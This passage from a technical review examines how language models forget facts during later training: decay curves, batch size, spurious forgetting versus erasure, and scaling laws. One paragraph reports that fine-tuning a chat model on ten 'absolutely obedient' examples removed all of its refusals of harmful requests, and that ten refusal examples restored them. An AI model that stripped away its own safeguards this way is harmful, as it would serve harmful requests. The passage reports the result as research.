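For the model resumed after 500 billion tokens, with identical wording and the memorization test, the published line reaches zero after $10^{11.02}$ tokens, or about 105 billion. A step at the full batch size covers 4.19 million tokens, which puts the end at about 25,000 steps:

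$$R(t) \approx 0.25\,\log_{10}\frac{25{,}000}{t}.$$

| Steps after the peak | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 25,000 | 0 |

Half of the gain disappears in the first 250 steps, while the last tenth would take 15,000 steps to disappear. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the measurements stop after about 1,500 steps, when roughly 30% of the gain should remain. A small change in slope beyond that point would greatly change the result. If the slope eased from 0.25 to 0.20 after the last measurement, the gain would last for about 50,000 steps.

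### Identical wording and paraphrase

Identical repetition produced a larger gain than paraphrased repetition on all three kinds of test. It also led to faster forgetting, and by step 2,000, about a thousand steps after the insertions ended, the two groups had similar gains. After paraphrased repetition, the model did nearly as well on a reworded sentence as on the original, whereas identical repetition favoured the exact wording. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from pretraining data improves models.

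The difference in forgetting speed is less general than the paper's abstract implies. Identically worded passages faded faster than paraphrased ones in seven of the nine comparisons in the table of decay constants. In the 1-billion-parameter model resumed after about 500 billion tokens, the paraphrased passages faded at least as fast. With a batch size of 128, the difference disappeared even in the 7-billion-parameter model, where identical wording had the higher decay constant in only one of nine comparisons, by 0.01. Fine-tuning usually uses small batches, so these results give little reason to expect paraphrased facts to fade more slowly in that setting. O'Neill and colleagues, who trained on one example at a time, also found that the style in which a model first learned a fact made no clear difference to whether the model retained it.

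### Batch size in steps and in tokens

Chang and colleagues conclude that larger batches make a model more resistant to forgetting. The table shows when the fitted lines reach zero, converted from their published values, for the 7-billion-parameter model whose training resumed after 500 billion tokens.

| Passages and test | Billions of tokens, batch 2,048 | Billions of tokens, batch 128 | Steps, batch 2,048 | Steps, batch 128 |
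|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, memorization | 105 | 2.8 | 25,000 | 10,800 |
| Identical, semantic | 95 | 3.1 | 23,000 | 11,800 |
| Identical, composition | 209 | 3.0 | 50,000 | 11,300 |
| Paraphrased, memorization | 234 | 2.8 | 56,000 | 10,500 |
| Paraphrased, semantic | 87 | 2.5 | 21,000 | 9,400 |
| Paraphrased, composition | 759 | 1.9 | 181,000 | 7,300 |

In the first row, the gain lasts for 37 times as many tokens with the large batch as with the small one, mostly because each large-batch step covers 16 times as many tokens. Measured in steps, the gain lasts only 2.3 times as long, and after 1,000 steps the two lines have nearly equal values, 0.35 for the large batch and 0.32 for the small one. The difference is much larger in the composition test on paraphrased passages, but the large-batch figure there is an extrapolation to more than a hundred times the measured range.

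The conclusion therefore depends on what you keep fixed. For a fixed amount of further training text, larger batches preserve more because the model gets through the text in fewer updates. Batch size matters much less for sentences the model saw in training if the number of updates is fixed instead. The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate batch size, because the small-batch runs started with a fresh optimizer state, which made their first steps unstable.

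### How often a fact must recur

If a gain lasts for 25,000 steps, a model that sees a fact less often than that loses each gain before the fact appears again. This interval, which Chang and colleagues call the learnability threshold, is 105 billion tokens long, or about ten appearances per trillion tokens of training data. Chang and colleagues use it to explain why models know so little about obscure subjects, however long pretraining lasts.

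The fitted line also implies something stricter. Suppose a fact recurs every $T$ steps, each encounter adds the same gain $g$ to its log-probability, and the gains fade independently of each other. Just before the next encounter, the model has

$$g\,\big[R(T) + R(2T) + R(3T) + \dots\big],$$

where the terms stop once $R$ reaches zero. This sum is 0.12$g$ for an interval of 10,000 steps, 0.35$g$ for 5,000, 2.4$g$ for 1,000 and 5.1$g$ for 500. It does not keep growing, since after 25,000 steps the oldest gains vanish as fast as new ones arrive. Chang and colleagues expect a fact that recurs often enough to accumulate probability until the model can produce it. On their own line, the accumulation levels off, and the model may never get there. If an answer needs five times the gain of a single encounter to overtake its rivals, the fact has to recur about every 500 steps, not every 25,000.

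The assumption of equal gains is reasonable, because Chang and colleagues found that each encounter added roughly the same amount, apart from a larger gain at the first. The assumption about fading is weaker, because they fitted the line to passages the model had seen ten times. Part of the total gain was already old by then, and a single gain probably fades faster at first. They also caution that the true threshold may differ from the fitted end points and may vary between kinds of fact, for instance with the number of similar facts in the data.

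Observations of ordinary pretraining fit the threshold only loosely. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 steps and counted how often each fact's subject and answer occurred together between tests. The model learned about 8% of the facts with one to ten occurrences. It also lost about 5% of those with more than a thousand, although a fact that comes up at least once every twenty steps on average should be safe. This may be partly because a text can mention a book and its author together without saying who wrote it.

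### Whether the curve reaches zero

An older study seems to contradict the idea that a gain eventually disappears. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) gave a model one pass over a held-out set of Wikipedia text in the middle of training, then resumed normal training on the rest of the collection. They measured exact memorization, the share of tokens in the held-out text that the model predicted correctly. This share fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly, changing by around 0.01 per pass through the training data in the first three passes and by at most around 0.001 in the last three. It seemed to approach a floor, which they call the forgetting baseline.

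The floor was higher in larger models, and *Forgetting in Language Models* also reports less forgetting in larger models at equal pretraining loss. The floor barely depended on whether the held-out text came in the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass. Showing the text several times before normal training resumed raised the floor by about 0.01. Spacing out the repetitions changed it by only about 0.001, regardless of the interval.

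Two features of the measure weaken the contradiction. Exact memorization counts every token the model predicts correctly, including tokens it would have predicted without seeing the text, so a floor above zero does not show that the model has kept any of what it learned from the text. In many of these runs, the model's loss on the held-out text also kept rising after exact memorization levelled off. The log-probabilities that Chang and colleagues track could keep falling in the same way.

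A better comparison is with a model that never saw the text. *Train Once, Answer All* found that the loss on a batch slowly drifts back to the level of such a model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, made this comparison over a much longer stretch of training than Chang and colleagues measured. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a newer model with 1 billion weights, after replacing some of the text with their own documents. They compared the result with the developers' published run, which used the same data in the same order without those documents. For documents that the model saw once, they measured how much including them raised the average log-probability per token, then subtracted the change for similar documents they had left out.

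The effect kept 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are too high because the measured peak was too low. The researchers had a checkpoint only every 1,000 updates, and the first one after an insertion came 495 updates late on average. The readings are still a useful check on the straight line. Using the middle of each range, the effect falls by about 55 points per tenfold increase in updates between the first two readings and 45 points between the last two, which is close to a straight line with a slight flattening.

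If the line from the worked example also starts 495 steps after the peak, it predicts 72%, 41% and 15%. These values agree well with the readings, but the example uses the 7-billion model. The published constants for the 1-billion model predict between 22% and 31% at the second reading and almost nothing at the third. The measured loss may be slower than this because Banaei and colleagues followed the official schedule, which reduces the learning rate to zero by the end.

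Under that schedule, a measurement taken only at the end of training would have hidden how much more the model forgot of early documents than of late ones. By then, both had left about equally strong traces, a gain of about 0.018 in log-probability per token. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had raised the log-probability by 0.0843 per token at their peak and kept 21% of that gain. Those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%, but their peak gain was only 0.0217 because the learning rate was lower by then. With a different schedule, the larger initial gain and the greater forgetting need not cancel, and in the pretraining runs of *Hubble* (2025), models remembered passages from early in training less well than passages from late in training.

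### One kind of fact after another

All of these curves come from runs where the later data were a broad mixture. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) moved closer to fine-tuning by teaching a model 23 kinds of fact in turn, such as birthplaces, official languages and manufacturers. Each kind had 10,000 facts in five wordings. They repeated the whole sequence for at least ten cycles, and after training on each kind they tested the model on all 23. They did this with BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, starting once from pretrained weights and once from random ones.

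The models without pretraining mostly remembered only what they had learned last. Their accuracy on one kind of fact often fell to zero as soon as training moved to the next kind, and ten cycles of repetition hardly helped. Where some accuracy remained, it correlated with how similar the newest kind's answers were to the tested kind's, at above 0.9 for almost all kinds. This suggests that the models were guessing from the answers in their most recent training data.

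Pretrained models also forgot in the first cycles, but they kept more with each cycle and eventually retained all 23 kinds of facts at once. In a BERT model that the researchers pretrained themselves, this ability appeared within the first 80,000 of 1.5 million steps and strengthened with further pretraining. However, some of the apparent retention may be knowledge the model already had, because the facts were real ones from Wikidata and BERT's pretraining data include Wikipedia. Chang and colleagues ruled out this possibility in their study by inventing their facts.

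In the pretrained models, learning related facts caused more forgetting than learning unrelated ones. For example, accuracy on official languages fell further when the model went on to learn native and working languages than when it learned occupations and record labels. Accuracy on a kind of fact sometimes collapsed for a single stage and recovered in the next. Most of these collapses followed training on a kind with very few possible answers, such as continents. They became rarer and shallower when Cao and colleagues mixed two, four or eight kinds into each stage, so narrow later stages cause harm that mixed pretraining batches avoid.

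### From mixed batches to a narrow fine-tuning run

The constants themselves shouldn't carry over to fine-tuning. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) studied how well a finished model predicts each batch from its own training. For a given learning-rate schedule, this depended mainly on how quickly weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, reduces the effect of old updates. That speed depends on the learning rate, weight-decay strength and batch size, and a typical fine-tuning run differs from OLMo's pretraining in all three.

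The general shape of the forgetting curve has better support. *FOREVER* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on a sequence of language tasks and found that the loss on earlier tasks rose fastest in the first steps of later training, then more slowly. Many curves have that shape, including logarithmic ones, and the study measured task performance rather than recall of facts.

O'Neill and colleagues ran the closest test with facts, teaching a model twenty facts in turn. They trained on each fact for 24 steps and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating it, scaled in nearly the same way as retainability. By the end, each of the first nineteen facts had been followed by between 24 and 456 steps of later training. The line from the worked example predicts that between 75% and 43% of the gain remains after that much training. A median of 69% of the gain remained for facts that were taught as repeated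 statements and about which the model could no longer answer any questions. The log-probabilities therefore lasted about as well as in pretraining, though the settings were so different that the match could be luck.

Yet the model's accuracy on those nineteen facts was only 1%, perhaps because every later example in a narrow run can favour the same few competing answers. Palit and colleagues saw recall in that setting collapse, return, and then decline more slowly, so a smooth curve may not describe it at all.

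The logarithmic line also doesn't account for the choice of later data. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same Llama model kept 92.4% of its PopQA facts after training on MATH and 7.7% after training on LAMA. With a decay constant of 0.25, the number of steps could explain this gap only if the model had trained for more than 2,000 times as many steps on LAMA as on MATH. This calculation is rough because exact match and retainability are different measures, but no plausible difference in steps is nearly that large.

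## Whether the facts are erased or only out of reach

O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that a model can fail every question about a fact and still keep a trace of it. Recall can therefore drop for two different reasons. In lost access, the model still stores a fact but no longer produces it, and further training or a change to the weights can bring it back. Erosion is the slow, lasting loss of individual facts.

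### A collapse within a few hundred steps

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, in sentences built from templates. The researchers tested the model on wordings it had never seen used for that person, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people.

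Recall of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. Fine-tuning on people from the original data caused no such collapse. In one run, the model recalled the attributes of 8,000 frequently mentioned people well but got only about half right for 120,000 rarer ones. Fine-tuning on the rarer people raised that share to nearly 70%.

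Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people barely changed the model's attention patterns, which determine which parts of the text it uses to predict an answer. A network with one hidden layer and no attention, which had learned to match random keys to 30 possible values, showed much the same collapse. They conclude that training on new people corrupts the associations stored in the feed-forward layers, and in a heading they describe much of the old knowledge as erased.

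The evidence does not prove that the facts are erased. Stable attention patterns rule out one way of losing access, but a model can also attend to the right place and retrieve the right information, only for something else to outweigh it. In an appendix, Zucchet and colleagues qualify the heading. The loss on the original people rose almost to that of a model that predicts answers only from how common they are, yet the fine-tuned model still got some answers right. A model that is right about some facts and confidently wrong about others can have the same average loss as one that has learned none of them.

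### Testing for erasure by retraining on other facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the missing facts were still in the model. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps, and later rose to only about 20%.

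They then took copies of the model saved throughout this training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Because each person's attributes were random, a copy that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero on the second half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of the later stage scored 96%. The scoring was also stricter than for the collapse figures, because answers had to match in full rather than only in the first word piece.

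Zheng and colleagues named this kind of loss spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of task alignment, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. In the first 150 steps, the weights moved within nearly the same set of directions as when the model had learned to answer the old questions, and the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions. These steps therefore seem to undo the training on the old questions but leave the facts from the biographies in place.

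The changes in the lower layers seemed to matter most, so the researchers froze the lowest seven layers and the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the word pieces) while the model learned about the new people. Final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned more than 99% of the new facts. A well-known older method, which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task, reached only 13%. Accuracy in the recovery test was 96%, so freezing prevented less than half of the recoverable loss.

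The same pattern occurs outside factual recall. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to adopt an absolutely obedient identity, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals raised the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original behaviour survived, because refusing is a single general behaviour and the ten examples may have retaught it. Ten examples could not restore thousands of separate facts unless the facts were still there.

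### Three phases in one run

Both of these studies would need a further intervention to show what had survived. Palit and colleagues found a case in which the facts came back without one. They pretrained an eight-layer, attention-only Transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, giving people in A answers from one half and people in B answers from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, with none of the old ones in the data.

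When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When all the new answers came from B's half, recall of B barely fell at first, but recall of A fell to 12% before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned the rest, and then declined slowly. In a version with feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, returned to 93%, and later declined to 75%.

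The two conditions differ only in the range of the new answers. This fits the temporary collapses that Cao and colleagues saw after training on facts with very few possible answers.

### How new answers push all old facts the same way

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory that maps keys to answers, as in the account of the invented places. The key of fact $i$ is

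$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i.$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for every fact, and $e_i$ is a random vector specific to fact $i$. Both have length 1. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In real text, facts about hometowns share such a component because sentences about hometowns resemble each other.

The model multiplies the key by a matrix to get a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. It then rescales the state to a fixed length (normalization), multiplies it by a second matrix, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

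$$p_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_2\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the state. Suppose the model now trains on $n$ new facts. Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state, so that training tries to move that state along $-\delta_b$. The change goes into $W_1$, which all facts share, so it also moves the state of every old fact $a$:

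$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average of the $\delta_b$. The approximation holds because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap $k_b\cdot k_a$ of any two keys is close to $\alpha$. Every old state then moves in the same direction at the same speed.

This movement is large only if the new facts' gradients don't cancel when averaged. The model has never seen the people in these facts, so at the start of fine-tuning it spreads probability over both halves of the answers. If the new answers all lie in one half, each new fact pushes probability towards that half and the pushes add up, whereas pushes towards different halves largely cancel.

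This may also explain why the random identifiers did so little damage in the experiment with invented places, even though their representations were fairly similar. If their answers ranged over many countries, the component shared by all the keys would have had little net effect, so only more specific similarities would have caused interference.

Fine-tuning can hide facts by shifting an answer's score by the same amount for every person. As an invented example, suppose a model scores four cities as possible hometowns for two people it learned about earlier. Oslo and Lima are in the half of the cities used for those earlier people, while Cairo and Quito are in the half that contains all the new answers. Fine-tuning adds 5 to Cairo's score and 3 to Quito's for everyone.

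| | Oslo | Lima | Cairo | Quito | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, before | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Oslo |
| First person, after | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | Cairo |
| Second person, before | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Lima |
| Second person, after | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Cairo |

The model now gets both hometowns wrong. For the first person, the probability of Oslo falls from 0.93 to 0.26, but Oslo is still 20 times as probable as Lima. Subtracting the same 5 and 3 from everyone's scores restores both answers. If fine-tuning had instead lowered Oslo's score by 2 and raised Lima's by 2 for the first person only, no single correction applied to all the facts would reliably restore Oslo, and the model would have started to lose that fact.

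The trained Transformer shows the same pattern. At the low point, it answered only 12% of the questions about A correctly, but it still ranked the right answer first within A's half for 86% of the questions about A. In the version with feed-forward layers, the figures were 53% and 97%.

### Why normalization withdraws the shift

The model rescales each state to a fixed length, so a larger common shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. If the common and individual parts are perpendicular and equally long, rescaling shrinks the individual part to 71% of its former size. In the simple model, the individual parts lost about a third of their size at the low point.

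At first, this dilution helps with the new facts. A model that knows its training data well is often confidently wrong about people it has never seen, and shrinking the individual parts weakens those wrong guesses. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers. Diluting them then does harm, so training reduces the shift.

Palit and colleagues express this in an equation for the length $s$ of the common shift:

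$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

The length of a new fact's individual part is $\sigma$. On average, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the right new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. In the first steps, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ is positive and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. Soon all the predictions for new people lie in the correct half, where the shared direction cannot help choose between answers, and $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ falls to almost zero. When $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ turns positive, the whole expression changes sign and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the equation reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}$.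 No term then shrinks the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never returned.

The collapse comes before the recovery because the model learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns any individual fact. The shared part of the gradients enters every state with weight $\alpha$, while a single fact's own gradient enters its state with weight $1/n$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $n = 128$ new facts, as in the simulations, the first weight is 64 times the second.

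Recovery remains incomplete for two reasons. The pull that removes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so it can stop before the shift is gone. Training also changes the output matrix $W_2$ to favour the new answers, and because $W_2$ comes after the normalization, nothing reverses that change. When Palit and colleagues froze $W_2$, recovered accuracy rose from 56% to 61%.

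Erosion comes from small overlaps between the individual parts of the keys. These overlaps push each old state in its own direction, and no term in the equations restores it, so the changes accumulate as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. When the simple model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer from a randomly chosen new fact.

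Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the erosion. Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every training step of the simple model. This stopped the old facts from collapsing, but after 5,000 steps the model recalled 45% of them, compared with 51% without the intervention. Replaying an eighth of the old facts protected the others from much of the collapse but little of the erosion.

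### Subtracting the shift from a small Transformer

In the Transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning had changed the score of every possible answer for each old fact. They averaged these changes over all the old facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline. This is strong evidence that the facts were still there, because one correction applied to 2,000 people can't contain their individual hometowns.

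When only the average change was kept and what was specific to each fact was discarded, recall still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower than in the real run. The average change leaves many old answers only slightly ahead of a new one, and small individual changes are then enough to put the new answer ahead. Both therefore contribute to the collapse, but only the individual changes cause lasting loss.

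Next, they restored one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning. Restoring the attention weights that determine what information the model passes on removed 84% of the common shift, while restoring those that determine which positions it reads from removed 11%. In the version with feed-forward layers, those layers accounted for about half of the shift, and the attention weights that pass on information accounted for most of the rest. This agrees with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues saw, but it shows that a model can lose access to facts while still reading from the right positions.

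Across different learning rates and batch sizes, recall of the old facts was lowest between step 34 and step 100. At that point the model always knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts, so the recovery depends on learning the new facts, not on the number of steps. However, the recovery doesn't begin at a fixed accuracy on the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, it began only when the model knew 89% of them.

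A higher learning rate deepened the collapse, although the theory does not predict this. In the version with feed-forward layers, halving the learning rate left only a shallow collapse. At least some of the extra forgetting seen at high learning rates may therefore be lost access, which measuring at the low point would exaggerate.

### Removing one direction from OLMo 2 1B

A pretrained language model has learned from far messier text. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked 422 true facts, about subjects such as manufacturers and citizenship, of which it initially answered 87% correctly. In some runs, the new facts were randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for invented people. In separate runs, they were the real manufacturers of real products, which the model did not know. No new answer began with the same word piece as an answer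 to a tracked fact.

Recall of the old facts at first rose to about 93%. For 47 of the 54 facts the model got wrong before fine-tuning, it had ranked the right answer above all other possible answers, but a continuation that wasn't an answer was more likely still. Training on documents that state facts made answers more likely in general, which corrected at least about half of these failures without teaching the model anything about those facts.

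Recall then collapsed. The questions about the old facts varied too much in form for the researchers to subtract an average shift from the scores, so they changed the weights instead. Any weight update is a sum of simple matrices, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The largest of these is the top singular component. If all the new facts push the model in a common direction, that push should dominate the update early on and appear in this component.

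They removed the top component from the update of each of 112 weight matrices, and compared the result with that of removing a random matrix of the same kind and size. In the table, the low point is at step 80. The runs with invented people use the smaller of two sets, which has 250 people.

| New facts and step | Old facts, as trained | Old, top component removed | Old, random component removed | New facts, as trained | New, top component removed |
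|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people, 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products, 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products, 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

The random control shows that the effect does not come from disturbing the weights by a certain amount. But the control is weak because removing a random matrix does not move the model back towards the weights it had before the update. Removing part of the actual update does, and undoing all of it would trivially restore every old fact.

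Palit and colleagues therefore also compared the edited model with the unedited model from earlier in the same run, when it knew as many new facts. For the products, when both knew 66% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old ones and the unedited model 72%. When both knew 34%, the edited model recalled 88% and the unedited model 73%. The edit does more than return the model to an earlier point in training, but going back would account for much of the improvement at step 400.

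Recall of the old facts recovered on its own only after training on the invented people. Palit and colleagues attribute this to whether a name gives a clue to the answer. An invented person's name gives no clue to their randomly assigned employer, so once the model is choosing among the right kind of answers, the shared direction no longer helps and training removes it. A product's name is often a clue to its manufacturer, as with car models and carmakers, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose and training never removes it.

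The unaided recovery was also modest. After 400 steps, the model trained on invented people recalled 38% of the old facts, less than the 55% recalled by the model trained on real products, which had never recovered. Useful training data usually contain many regularities like those that kept the old facts hidden, so it would be unwise to rely on longer training to bring them back.

### How far this explanation reaches

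Palit and colleagues describe their simple model as deliberately extreme and expect the recovery to be weaker on real data. They tested only one pretrained language model, and the invented people and real products differ in more than what their names reveal. The old facts in the language model also came from pretraining, and the individual part of a fact learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to damage. Zheng and colleagues' 96% may not hold for short fine-tuning runs either, because their model had learned its facts over 80,000 steps from five differently worded biographies per person.

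Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be a concrete form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe. However, Zheng and colleagues chose the new people's attributes from the same lists as the old people's, and Zucchet and colleagues also generated both groups in the same way. When both groups are generated this way, Palit and colleagues' models forget slowly and do not collapse, so something other than a narrow range of new answers must have caused the sudden losses in the two earlier studies.

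One possible cause is the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues observed. Their model gave confident wrong answers about new people, which makes the loss very high, and the quickest way to lower it is to make the model less confident. If training lowers confidence for all names, the loss on the old people will rise too. That would explain why it rose almost to the level of a model that predicts answers only from how common each one is, but neither study isolates this effect.

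### Stored facts that the model could never retrieve

A model can also fail to answer a question about a fact it still stores. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion weights on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. They trained the models either on the biographies first and the questions afterwards (two-stage training) or on both together (mixed training). They then asked the models questions about the other half of the people, who had appeared only in the biographies.

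Models from mixed training were more than 38 percentage points better at answering questions. But models from both kinds of training could correctly complete at least 88.7% of the biographical statements, so the second stage of two-stage training had not erased the facts. The two-stage models had never learned to retrieve most of them when asked a question.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to the cues the models had learned to use. Each person had one biography, and its six sentences always came in the same order, so a model could learn to predict someone's job from all the preceding text, not just the name. A question supplies the name and the kind of attribute but none of the surrounding sentences. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the job from a model's internal state. When a Llama model trained in two stages had read just the name and a phrase such as "was involved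 in work as", the classifier was 47.8% as accurate as when the model had read the full biography up to that point. After mixed training, the figure was 81.6%.

They also compared the models' internal representations of a fact in a biography and in a question. For the job attribute, the two were similar enough for successful recall in 76% of cases after mixed training and in 20% after two-stage training. This comparison is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers measured similarity in a subspace chosen partly to separate failed recall from successful recall. The classifier results do not depend on that choice.

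Studies of forgetting should ask the same question before and after the later training stage. If someone teaches a model facts through documents, trains it on chat data, and only then tests it with questions, a low score may mean that the model couldn't answer them even before the chat training.

### What would count as erasure

It is easier to show that a model has retained a fact than to show that the fact is gone. Under Zheng and colleagues' formal definition, a model has retained its old knowledge if some further training, on data that contain none of the old facts, brings its loss on those facts back to the former level. One successful attempt is enough to show retention, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because different training might have worked.

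The two-stage experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that such failures occur with stored facts. Its second stage follows the same procedure as the recovery test, training the models on questions about half of the people and then asking about the rest. The models failed on many of the questions about the rest, although they could still complete the biographies. Zheng and colleagues' test worked so well partly because their biographies varied in wording and order, which makes it harder for a model to tie a fact to one context.

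A convincing case for erasure would need several measurements that agree:

- The model answered the question correctly before the later stage, and recovery training that works on a copy from that time fails on a copy from afterwards.
- The log-probability of the right answer, in the original wording as well as in a question, has returned to that of a comparable model that never learned the fact.
- The right answer ranks no higher than chance among answers of the same kind, even after researchers remove any shift common to all the old facts.
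- The model needs as many steps to relearn the fact as to learn a new one of the same difficulty. Faster relearning, known as savings, is an old sign of surviving memory in both people and neural networks.

None of these studies applies all four tests to the same facts, so the share of facts each failed to recover is only an upper limit on the share erased. Zheng and colleagues failed to recover about 4% of answers at the end of their later stage. Palit and colleagues' simple model still got 9% of the old facts wrong after about 1,000 steps, even without the part of the update that acts on the shared direction.

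The pretraining comparison by Banaei and colleagues comes closer to measuring erasure, because its baseline is a model that never saw the documents. The traces they measured faded over thousands of updates, which is too slow to explain recall that disappears in the first hundred updates.

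## How model size, spare capacity and learning rate change retention

Researchers who vary model size or learning rate usually measure forgetting by the loss on pretraining text or by scores on general benchmarks. Neither measures how many facts a model retains from an earlier fine-tuning stage, so these experiments give only indirect evidence about such facts. They are still useful because experiments on facts seldom vary one setting at a time. For example, Chen and colleagues found that Mistral kept far more of its quiz answers than Llama, but Mistral was also trained at a fifth of Llama's learning rate.

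### A formula for models of different sizes

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text. They then fine-tuned each one on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers from the arXiv repository, Wikipedia articles and company emails. The amount of new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and they mixed in between 0% and 5% of pretraining text. In each of 1,500 runs, they took the model at the point where its loss on held-out fine-tuning text was lowest, and measured its loss on pretraining text. The results closely follow

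$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $L_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ and $L_{\text{pt}}$ are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and $p$ is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The researchers fitted the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each kind of text.

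For arXiv papers, $A$ is 1,523, $B$ is 544, $E$ is 0.06, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.30. With 3 million tokens of papers and no pretraining text, the middle term for the smallest model is

$$\frac{1{,}523 \times 3{,}000{,}000^{0.30}}{41{,}000{,}000^{0.74}} \approx \frac{1{,}523 \times 87.7}{430{,}000} \approx 0.31.$$

For the largest model, the denominator is about 5.46 million and the term is 0.024. If 1% of the mixture is pretraining text, $1 + Bp$ is 6.44. Raising that to the power 0.74 gives 3.97, so the term shrinks to about a quarter.

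| Predicted rise in loss | 41 million weights | 1.27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Middle term, no pretraining text | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Middle term, 1% pretraining text | 0.078 | 0.006 |
| Whole rise including $E$, no pretraining text | 0.371 | 0.084 |
| Whole rise including $E$, 1% pretraining text | 0.138 | 0.066 |

The constant $E$ has little to do with the new data. Bethune and colleagues explain that the loss would rise somewhat even if training continued on pretraining text alone. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, which improves the model, and fine-tuning at a higher rate undoes part of that improvement. In the largest model, $E$ makes up most of the predicted rise, so adding 1% of pretraining text reduces the total rise by only about a fifth. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it claims that 1% prevents forgetting.

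Even so, 1% is very little data, about 600,000 tokens in one run of the smallest model. The benefit depends on the new text. The same 1% divides the middle term by about 2 for Wikipedia and by about 28 for a set of mathematics problems, which are much less like the pretraining data. The problems also cause more forgetting to begin with. For the smallest model and 3 million tokens, the middle term is 0.64 for the problems and 0.10 for Wikipedia.

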